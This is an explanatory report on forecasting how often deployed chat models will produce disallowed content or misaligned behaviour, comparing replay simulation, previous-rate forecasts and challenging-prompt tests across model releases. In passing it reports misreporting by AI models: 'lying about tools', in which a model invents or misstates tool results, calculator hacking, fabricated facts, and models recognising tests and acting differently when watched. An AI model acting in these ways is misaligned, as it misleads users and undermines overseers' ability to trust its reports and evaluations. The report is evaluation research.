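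A developer may want to divide its categories further, because broad totals can hide changes within them. Extremism, for instance, covers both praise for a movement and practical help with recruiting, and the rates of the two could change in opposite directions. But the smaller categories would each have fewer flagged replies to count.

At a rate of 5 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 turns contains about 10 flagged replies. If a developer counts 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000. Two samples of this size from an unchanged model would differ by a factor of 1.5 or more about 40% of the time, so many apparent changes in such a category would be noise. A category as common as harassment produces about 120 flagged replies in the same sample, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%.

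Dividing the rarer category into five equal parts would leave about 2 flagged replies in each. Any one part would have roughly a one in seven chance of showing none, in which case the previous-rate forecast for it would be close to zero. Measuring a rate of 1 per 100,000 to within about 20% takes around 10 million turns, fifty times the sample in this example.

### Borrowing information from similar categories

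Statisticians have a standard compromise for many small groups, called partial pooling or empirical Bayes. Actuaries use the same idea to set insurance premiums for groups with few claims, and they call the weight on a group's own record its credibility. The estimate for each category is a mixture of its own rate and the average rate of similar categories:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × shared rate

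In *PEBS* (2026), which applies the method to the ratings of individual human annotators, the weight is

w = real variance between groups ÷ (real variance between groups + chance variance)

If the groups differ by much more than chance would produce, w is close to 1 and each group's estimate stays near its own rate. As the differences shrink to what chance alone would produce, w falls toward 0 and every estimate moves toward the average.

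Suppose a developer divides a category into five and finds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 flagged replies in 200,000 turns. The average is 10 and the variance of the counts is 22.5. For rare events, chance alone produces a variance about equal to the average count, which is 10. The remaining 12.5 is an estimate of the real variance, so w = 12.5 ÷ 22.5, or about 0.56. The lowest count becomes

0.56 × 4 + 0.44 × 10 ≈ 6.7 replies, or 3.3 per 100,000 instead of 2.

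The highest count falls from 16 to about 13.3, or from 8 to 6.7 per 100,000.

*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for counts:

estimate = (count + m × shared rate) ÷ (turns + m)

Here m is the weight given to the shared rate, measured in turns. In the example m is 160,000, and the lowest category again gets (4 + 8) ÷ 360,000, or 3.3 per 100,000. With ten times as many turns and 40 flagged replies, the estimate would be 2.2 per 100,000, because the category's own data would have much more weight. Adding half a reply to every count, as Williams and colleagues do, is the same formula with m equal to 1, and it matters only when a count is close to zero.

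The estimates depend heavily on which categories are pooled. Pooling extremism with all the other categories in the first table would pull its rate of 4.6 towards an average of about 30. *Poisson Inventory Models with Many Items* (2025), which applies the method to demand for stocked goods, treats when to sort items into types first as a separate problem. It also finds that planning around a single estimated rate can lead to very poor decisions, and that estimating the probability of each level of demand works better. Similarly, a developer that wants to keep a category below 10 per 100,000 would need to estimate the chance of exceeding 10 as well as a best guess, such as 7.

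Pooling also can't supply information that the data lack. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) tested pooling on simulated counts of new words. Pooling eight words made the estimates of two shared quantities about twice as precise, but it could not separate causes that have identical effects on the counts. Similarly, pooling several categories would not reveal whether the rate in the hate category doubled because of the model or because of its users.

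Nobody appears to have published a test of partial pooling on AI misuse rates, but the figures from Williams and colleagues allow a rough one on the challenging-prompts equation, where separate fits had large errors. If all the categories except extremism share one α and each keeps its own β, the shared α is about 0.23, so a test score only weakly affects the forecast. The prediction for non-violent wrongdoing rises from 0.7 to about 8 per 100,000, which cuts the error from 16× to 1.4×. The error for sexual content falls from 2.0× to about 1.5×, and the other six change little.

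This calculation covers only one release, uses rounded figures, and was made with the outcome already known. It suggests that pooling would prevent the worst misses, but not that it would forecast better than simply reusing the previous rate. Even with a shared α, the previous-rate forecast is closer to the actual rate in six of the eight categories.

### When the list of categories changes

All of these methods work only if a category means the same thing from one model to the next. When OpenAI renamed "violence" to "gore" in July 2026, it left the test unchanged, so the old scores still apply. Merging "hate" with "harassment" in its challenging-prompts test disrupted comparisons between models more.

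If a developer also merged hate and harassment in its real-use counts, it could not just add the old rates, because that would count a reply twice if both graders had flagged it. For GPT-5.4, the sum is 102.4 per 100,000, but the merged rate would be only 63.4 if every hateful reply had also counted as harassment. The forecast for the next model could therefore be off by up to 1.6× even if the model's behavior had not changed. The study's harassment category is supposed to exclude hate, which suggests the higher figure, but OpenAI said it merged the tests because they overlapped.

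Merging categories can also hide changes, depending on which ones are combined. Hate and harassment rose and fell together at all three releases, so a merged category would have shown the same pattern. But merging the two kinds of wrongdoing would have hidden a rise of about a quarter in violent wrongdoing between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because the combined rate fell from 43.3 to 38.1.

A developer can repair such breaks by regrading old conversations under the new definitions. The rates in the first table are comparable because Williams and colleagues used the same set of categories for all four models. They also recalculated GPT-5's test scores because the graders had changed since its release.

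If a metric's definition widens and older models aren't rescored, a new model can look less safe just because the definition changed. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a "safe completion rate" on its challenging prompts, which covers the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI warns readers not to compare these scores directly with those in earlier cards, and lists new scores for some older models alongside the new model's.

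## Does replaying old conversations with the new model give a better forecast?

The previous-rate forecast uses only the old model's record, and challenging prompts test the new model only on unusually hard questions. Deployment simulation tests the new model on the ordinary messages that users sent to the old one.

### How a simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent traffic. It keeps each message with the conversation that led up to it and deletes everything afterwards, including the old model's reply.
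2. The new model answers each of these prefixes, with settings and tools that resemble the live service as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list of categories and fixes the graders' instructions. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
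5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

In the simulation of GPT-5.4, for example, the grader for hate flagged about 25 replies per 100,000. After the model's release, the grader flagged 39 per 100,000, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6.

The method is easy to extend. A set of hard prompts takes new work for each kind of failure, but the developer can use the same conversations for all of them. OpenAI points out that it can cover more behaviour by simulating more traffic, which takes computing time rather than staff time.

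The audit in the third step is less useful for forecasting misuse, because Williams and colleagues used it to look only for new forms of misalignment. A test after the fact, on a simulation of GPT-5.1, showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. They call this limited evidence, since it is one fairly common behaviour. The audit did not look for new kinds of misuse, such as a type of fraud that none of the categories covers.

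The second step is easy when a reply is only text. It is much harder when the model searches the web or edits files, because the websites and files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore use another model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and network services that it can read but not change.

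They tried this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The ChatGPT forecasts discussed below did not have this improvement.

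### Whose conversations the study used

The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowing the outcomes, while those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructions.

The sample also leaves out OpenAI's staff and users who do not share their data for model improvements.

Some of these exclusions probably remove misuse. A person who knows a request is incriminating has a reason to open a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing. Someone who wants to send abuse or scam messages to thousands of people would do better to use the API than to type into ChatGPT. A user might also attach a photograph of the person they want to harass.

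Other exclusions probably have the opposite effect. Office workers have good reason to behave on an account their employer controls, so leaving out business accounts likely makes the measured rate higher than the rate across all users.

The net effect therefore depends on the category. Many people who ask for sexual content or insults don't feel they have much to hide, so the sample may represent them reasonably well. It is less likely to represent people planning violence well.

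The exclusions also mean that a forecast that is accurate for the included traffic may be wrong for all traffic. Suppose the included traffic has an extremism rate of 5 per 100,000, and an equal amount of excluded traffic has a rate of 20 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 12.5 per 100,000, which is 2.5 times what a perfect forecast for the included traffic would predict.

Preparing the data can also affect the results. OpenAI automatically removes identifying details from conversations before using them. In its work on GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that this step caused false flags for fabricated facts and that it might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

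### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

A developer may only want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. To predict this, the study compares two simulations on the same prefixes, one with the old model's replies and one with the new model's. The table shows how often this comparison correctly predicted the direction of change across three releases, in the nine categories that also have challenging prompts.

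| Size of the realised change | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Simulation predicted the direction of larger changes very well, and it was right for 84% of them when Williams and colleagues included all twenty categories. It did little better than chance on smaller changes, but these matter less because a developer seldom needs to know whether a rate will rise by a tenth or fall by a tenth.

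Simulation was right in 12 cases and challenging prompts in 7, but this gap rests partly on very few flagged replies. It comes from five cases, three in extremism and two in violent wrongdoing. In extremism, the challenging prompts produced only ties, which count as wrong, while simulation predicted all three changes correctly. Simulation forecast 1.3 flagged replies per 100,000 for each new model, compared with simulated rates of 0.7, 1.9 and 0.8 for the old models. In simulations of about 200,000 replies, each difference is roughly one flagged reply. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

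Simulation predicted the wrong direction for only one large change, the rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, while the realised rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Simulation also predicted the wrong direction for sexual content at the other two releases.

These scores group cases by what happened after release, which a developer cannot know beforehand. For a release decision, it is more useful to know what happened when the simulations predicted a large change. In the published figures, the two simulated rates differ by at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 cases. The actual rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12, and by at least 1.5× in 7. Three of the five cases that fell short of 1.5× came from a single release, GPT-5.2. A large predicted change is therefore worth investigating, though the actual change is often smaller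 than forecast.

### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all three releases and twenty categories, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The 60 predicted rates correlate with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are far more common than others and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate forecast, which uses no simulation.

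Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with both alternatives. Simulation was more accurate than the forecasts from challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, including all 4 in which the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was also more accurate on average, but the researchers corrected this comparison after seeing the outcomes and do not treat it as confirmation.

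The previous-rate forecast was harder to beat. Simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories but was not better on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally accurate, simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

Simulation was more accurate than the previous-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the realised rate had changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first result in its summary, since large changes matter most in a risk assessment. But arithmetic alone would produce a similar pattern, because the previous-rate forecast is off by exactly the size of the change. A method that was always off by 1.5× would beat it in every category that changed by more than that and lose in every category that changed by less, even if the method could not tell large changes from small ones.

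The better argument for simulation is that it can detect changes that the old rate cannot. The clearest example is "lying about tools", a misalignment category in which the model misstates what its tools returned or invents a result. Its rate rose from 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 207 for GPT-5.4, and the simulation had predicted 198.

### Misuse without misalignment

The table shows GPT-5.4's results for only the eleven disallowed-content categories, because misalignment dominates the average over all twenty. The last two categories in the table have no challenging prompts.

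| Category | Simulation | Realised rate | Error, simulation | Error, last rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1× | 1.2× |
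| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.6× |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× | 1.5× |

Simulation came closer than the previous-rate forecast in seven of the first nine categories, although the difference is tiny for sexual content and violence. Across those nine, it also did slightly better on the study's own statistical score, which gives a forecast a larger penalty when it makes the observed count less probable. In units of 0.00001, its gains in seven categories total 10.6 and its losses in harassment and self-harm total 7.8. Adding the last two categories raises the losses to 11.4, which puts the previous-rate forecast narrowly ahead.

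Simulation gave the better forecast for only four of the nine misalignment categories, and it lost by a far larger margin. Most of that margin came from fabricated facts, where it predicted 127 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 322, and from calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 and the actual rate was 35.2.

So simulation looks somewhat better for misuse than the overall result suggests. But the categories were divided this way only after the results were known. The margin is also so small that a different result for either harassment or hate could reverse it.

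The forecasts were also too low in eight of the eleven categories. The nine comparable forecasts add up to 208 per 100,000, below the 225 measured for GPT-5.2, but the actual total was 274. A developer who looked only at the total would have expected a slight improvement, when in fact the rate rose by about a fifth.

The earlier releases offer another check. The next table, calculated from the published rates, covers the same nine categories.

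| Release | Categories where simulation was closer | Median error, simulation | Median error, last rate | Largest error, simulation | Largest error, last rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8 of 9 | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 17.9× |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 9 | 1.9× | 1.3× | 4.0× | 2.5× |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 1.5× | 1.4× | 3.5× | 5.6× |

Over all 27 cases, the median error is about 1.55× for simulation and 1.47× for the last rate, so the two are about equally accurate in a typical category. Simulation mainly avoided some very large misses. In the largest of these, for extremism at GPT-5.1, the old rate was based on almost no flagged replies.

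For GPT-5.2, however, simulation did clearly worse. It predicted that all nine rates would fall and that the total would fall by almost a third, but the total fell by only 3%. The rate of violent wrongdoing was four times the forecast. The challenging prompts were also falsely reassuring, since GPT-5.2 failed on them less often than GPT-5.1 in every category where either model failed.

A change in what users sent may explain much of this. GPT-5.2's simulated total was 141 per 100,000 on GPT-5.1's prefixes but apparently about 222 on its own users' prefixes, close to the realised 225. If both simulations used the same setup, the new model really was safer on the old messages, and those messages were no longer a good basis for forecasting.

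### What outside auditors can do with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. To find out how well others could forecast without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They took 100,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply.

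The average error rose from 1.75× with recent OpenAI traffic to 2.44× with WildChat. Both figures are averages over categories, so they are higher than the median of 1.5× quoted above. For most categories, the forecast was still within a factor of three of the actual rate. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

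That accuracy is enough for rough screening, since an auditor could tell a category that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. But the auditor could not verify a developer's claim that a new model produces 30% less hateful content, because the typical error is several times larger than the claimed improvement.

Outside auditors usually cannot see the model's private reasoning, or chain of thought, but this matters less for misuse than for misalignment. Graders in the misalignment categories read the chain of thought, and without it the average error in those categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. The disallowed-content graders do not depend on it, so an outsider can judge a reply about extremism much as OpenAI does.

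Public data also let an auditor compare companies by running the same WildChat prefixes through models from several developers, which no company can easily do with its private logs. But WildChat came from people using ChatGPT, and the authors say it is unclear whether the data predict other companies' models equally well. Its users had also agreed to the release of their transcripts, which may have deterred people with something to hide.

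A sample of 100,000 is small for rare categories, too. At GPT-5.4's realised rate for extremism, it would contain about five flagged replies.

### Why it helps that the prompts are real

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, for instance by refusing a request it would otherwise grant. The test then underestimates how common misuse will be. Replaying real messages from old conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

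Williams and colleagues checked this by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each was ordinary use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of production conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of traditional tests. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations, almost the same as for production ones.

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the production conversations it mislabeled as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

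A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it unprompted, so the study also searched the models' reasoning for such thoughts. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 0.12% of production conversations, but in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. In the simulations, all the measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values.

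The benefit for forecasting misuse is smaller than these contrasts suggest. The traditional tests in this comparison were coding tasks, mathematics problems, question-answering sets and artificial situations designed to tempt a model into deception. OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real conversations, so they should contain few clues that they are tests. Real messages should have a greater advantage over misuse tests written by researchers.

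The benefit may also shrink as models improve. When OpenAI simulated staff coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, it found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. The last figure is not a clean baseline because several models produced those sessions. But a judge model mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones only 42.6% of the time, which suggests that the simulation could still be told apart from real work.

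Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer after excluding every task in which either model had mentioned a test. The small difference is mildly reassuring, although this check can only exclude tasks in which a model stated its suspicion that it was being tested.

### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI began publishing estimates of this kind in the GPT-5.4 system card in March 2026. For GPT-5.5 in April, it replayed GPT-5.4's conversations and reported the resulting rates directly. OpenAI called the procedure experimental and warned of "significant biases", because GPT-5.4's simulated rates did not match its real ones even on its own traffic.

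The July card for GPT-5.6 Sol handles that problem by comparing two simulations. Both use conversations from GPT-5.5, and the predicted change is

predicted change = GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rate ÷ GPT-5.5's simulated rate

If the simulation misses a third of harmful replies from both models, the ratio is still correct because the factor of two thirds cancels, but the ratio is wrong if the simulation misses a third from one model and half from the other.

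This can help, as it did in forecasting GPT-5.4's harassment rate. In simulations on GPT-5.2's traffic, the rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The simulated rate was too low for GPT-5.2, whose realised rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's realised rate was 63.4, so using 36.5 as the forecast gives an error of 1.7×. Multiplying 56.0 by the ratio of the two simulated rates (36.5/37.6) gives a forecast of 54.4 and reduces the error to 1.2×.

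Doing the same for all 27 cases lowers the median error to about 1.4×, a little better than either simulation or the last rate alone, but with so few cases the improvement could easily be luck. The method also carries over any error in the old rate. For extremism at GPT-5.1, it would have been off by a factor of about 11 because it multiplies GPT-5's near-zero count.

Only two of the changes predicted for GPT-5.6 Sol passed OpenAI's statistical test. Disallowed sexual content was predicted to rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful mental-health replies were predicted to fall roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test had a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories. If ten categories had no real change, the test would still flag one of them on average.

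The forecast for sexual content deserves particular caution because simulation had wrongly predicted whether that category's rate would rise or fall at all three releases in the study. But OpenAI had improved its simulation by July. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median of only 1.2×. OpenAI concluded that the predicted rise did not materially change the model's overall risk.

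The card for GPT-6 Astra followed eight weeks later. The previous card had put its forecasts in the section on model safety. In the Astra card, that section reports results on challenging prompts and other tests built around difficult cases, but it does not forecast how often ChatGPT users will receive disallowed content. Neither does the corresponding section for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added on 22 September.

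OpenAI simulated Astra and GPT-6 Sol on its own staff's coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. In a similar comparison over 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66.

OpenAI describes these results as a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety outside the company. A misuse forecast would be most valuable for Astra because of its cyber abilities, but conversations with its predecessors might not have provided a good one.

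## How are such forecasts checked, and where do their errors come from?

Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release means little if the developer chooses the method of comparison after seeing that rate. With twenty categories and a free choice of weeks, graders and scoring methods, the developer could nearly always find a comparison in which the forecast did well.

The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which forecasters file their predictions and how they will judge them in a dated record before seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. They fixed the categories, the scoring rule, the statistical tests and the measurement window, which ran from 7 to 21 days after release. They also named the two forecasts that simulation had to beat, the previous rate and the equation fitted to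 challenging prompts. Each grader's instructions must stay the same before and after release.

Misuse rates vary while a model is in service, so whether a forecast looks accurate can depend on which two weeks are chosen for measurement. Its error also needs to be compared with those of other forecasting methods, because an error of 1.5× is less impressive if repeating the earlier model's rate would have done about as well.

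### How to score a forecast

The study mostly describes its results in factor errors, but its registered tests use *binomial log loss*. If the forecast for a category is p and the grader then flags K of N replies, the loss per reply is

loss = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

The loss is lower when the forecast made the observed count more probable.

Log loss rewards forecasters for reporting the rate they actually expect. If the true rate is q and the forecast is p, the average loss is −q log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only when p = q, so any other forecast does worse on average. Factor error doesn't have this property. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rate is equally likely to be 10 or 40 per 100,000. Forecasting the expected rate, 25, gives the best average log loss, but forecasting 20, which is off by 2× either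 way, gives the best average factor error.

Log loss gives much more weight to common categories. For rare events, a forecast's loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about

q × log(q ÷ p) − q + p

The table applies this formula to three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast | Realised rate | Factor error | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
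| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 2.5 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 8.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 105 |

Extremism had the largest factor error of these forecasts, but the error on fabricated facts added about forty times as much log loss. The comparison between simulation and the previous rate therefore depends heavily on a few common categories. In the table's units, simulation did worse than the previous rate by 65 in total over the twenty categories. It did worse by about 100 on fabricated facts alone, so it would have been ahead without that category.

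Log loss penalises overestimates more than underestimates of the same factor. If the true rate is q, forecasting half of it adds about 0.19q to the expected loss, while forecasting double adds about 0.31q. Someone deciding whether to release a model would probably want underestimates penalised more, so it makes sense to report whether each forecast was too high or too low alongside the score.

A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite loss if even one harmful reply appeared. Jeffreys smoothing prevents this by using the formula (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). For these tests, Williams and colleagues smooth only the forecasts and score them against the raw counts from real use.

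### What happened to the GPT-5.4 registration

To compare simulation with another method, the study calculates the difference in loss for each category and averages the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The study therefore recalculates the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences, and counts how often the result favours simulation at least as much as the real average does. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of them favoured simulation at least that much.

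Williams and colleagues report three versions of the results:

| Version | State of knowledge | p-value against previous rate | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April 2026 | After release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final | Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, but kept the same categories, window, scoring rule and tests. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, the day after the second registration.

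They then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured simulation. One was in the calculation of the forecasts from challenging prompts. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The copying error made the previous-rate forecast look far worse than it was, giving it an excess loss of about 226 instead of about 5 by the formula above. That difference accounts for nearly all of the move from 0.20 to 0.66.

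The registered tests therefore confirm little about which method is better. Simulation did not significantly beat the previous rate in any version. Its lowest p-value against challenging prompts, 0.006, came from a blind test in which the challenging-prompts method contained a mistake. The comparison with the corrected method gave a p-value of 0.047 but was no longer blind. The test also treats the categories as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small.

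The corrections affected only the rival forecasts, so the simulation's errors for GPT-5.4 still come from blind predictions. These were the April predictions, though, and only the March ones could have informed the decision to release the model. The March predictions did not beat either rival at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

### Faulty simulation or changed traffic

A forecast from replayed conversations can fail because the simulation imitates the live service badly, or because the new model's conversations differ from the old ones. Williams and colleagues separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic once that traffic exists. Any gap between this replay and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the simulation, apart from chance. They then compare this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's traffic. The model and the simulation are the same in both, so a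 gap between them comes from the traffic. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

forecast ÷ realised = (forecast ÷ replay on own traffic) × (replay on own traffic ÷ realised)

If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel. A developer that fixed only its simulation could then make its forecasts worse.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, an error of 21×. Chance can't explain this gap, since 35.2 per 100,000 is nearly 250 flagged replies in the sample of 700,000. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by only 3.2×.

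OpenAI suspects that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which it has since fixed. The difference in software could matter a great deal for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool. OpenAI estimates that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect simulation. It calls this good news because it expects improving a simulation to be easier than correcting a mismatch in traffic.

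The figures for the previous release are less encouraging. The study's published rates appear to include a replay of GPT-5.2 on its own traffic, which allows the same calculation. All rates are per 100,000.

| Category | Forecast from GPT-5.1's traffic | Replay on own traffic | Realised rate | Error from traffic | Error from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.8× | 1.2× |
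| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.2× | 1.1× |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 2.7× | 1.1× |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 1.9× | 1.2× |
| Violence | 5.6 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6× | 1.0× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 22.3 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 1.1× | 1.5× |

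Here, changed traffic contributed more to the error than the simulation did in seven of the nine categories, and even a perfect imitation of the live service would have left two errors above 4×. The larger of the two is uncertain because a self-harm forecast of 1.3 represents only about two flagged replies. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI ran both replays with the same setup. If it did, the 2.5× limit describes only one release and is not a general ceiling on errors from changed traffic.

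"Traffic" here includes the old model's earlier replies in each prefix, and the calculation can't separate their effect from a change in users' requests.

A developer can run half of this check before release, because it can always replay the current model's traffic through that same model. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2×. The larger errors were concentrated in rare categories and were mostly consistent with chance. If two samples from an unchanged model contain about 10 flagged replies each, their rates will differ by up to about 2.1× nine times out of ten. With 100 each, they will differ by up to about 1.3×.

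The error could be larger for the next model, because the traffic may change or the model may use its tools in ways that the simulation handles less well. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues note that the record of the original session helps their tool simulator less when the new model takes a substantially different path.

Models that recognise a test may behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave. The study concerned misalignment, and misuse tests could show a different pattern.

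### Mistakes by the grader

These checks compare what a grader flagged in simulation with what it flagged in real use. The two numbers can match exactly even if the grader misjudged how many replies were harmful in both settings.

Suppose a grader flags 90% of harmful replies, which is its *sensitivity*, and correctly passes 99.99% of harmless ones, which is its *specificity*. It will report

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

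A true rate of 10 per 100,000 produces 9 correct flags and about 10 false alarms, for a measured rate of about 19. A true rate of 20 produces a measured rate of about 28, so when the harm doubles, the measured rate rises by a factor of only 1.5. A developer that had forecast no change would record an error of 1.5× when its real error was 2×. False alarms can therefore make forecasts of rare harms look more accurate than they are.

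Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the measured rate of 28 per 100,000, this gives 0.00018 ÷ 0.8999, or 20 per 100,000.

The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. A measured rate of 19 would correspond to a true rate of about 4 if the specificity were 99.985%, but about 16 if it were 99.995%. To estimate the false-alarm rate directly to within about 20%, people would have to read some 250,000 harmless replies to find about 25 false alarms.

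People have far less to read if they check only the flagged replies. In a sample of 200,000, this grader would flag about 38, and readers would find 18 of them harmful. That gives 9 per 100,000, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 10 per 100,000. Checking the sensitivity is harder because the two harmful replies that the grader missed are among the almost 200,000 that it passed.

The published rates limit how often some of the graders can raise false alarms. False alarms can't outnumber flags, and the extremism grader flagged only 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, so its specificity on that traffic was probably above 99.99%. False alarms could therefore explain the later rise to 4.6 only if the grader wrongly flagged GPT-5.4's replies more often. The limit is much looser for harassment, where the lowest measured rate for any of the four models was 32.0 per 100,000.

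### Harms that nobody listed

Forecasts by category don't cover harms outside those categories, so Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic would contain no new type of misalignment at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. An automated audit searched the sample of about 700,000 conversations, and a new type had to appear at least ten times to count against the prediction.

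The threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 follows from the sample size of 700,000 replies. A type with that true rate would appear 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were at most ten new types, as the researchers assumed, the chance that any type at or above the threshold would appear fewer than ten times is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. The audit found no new types, as predicted.

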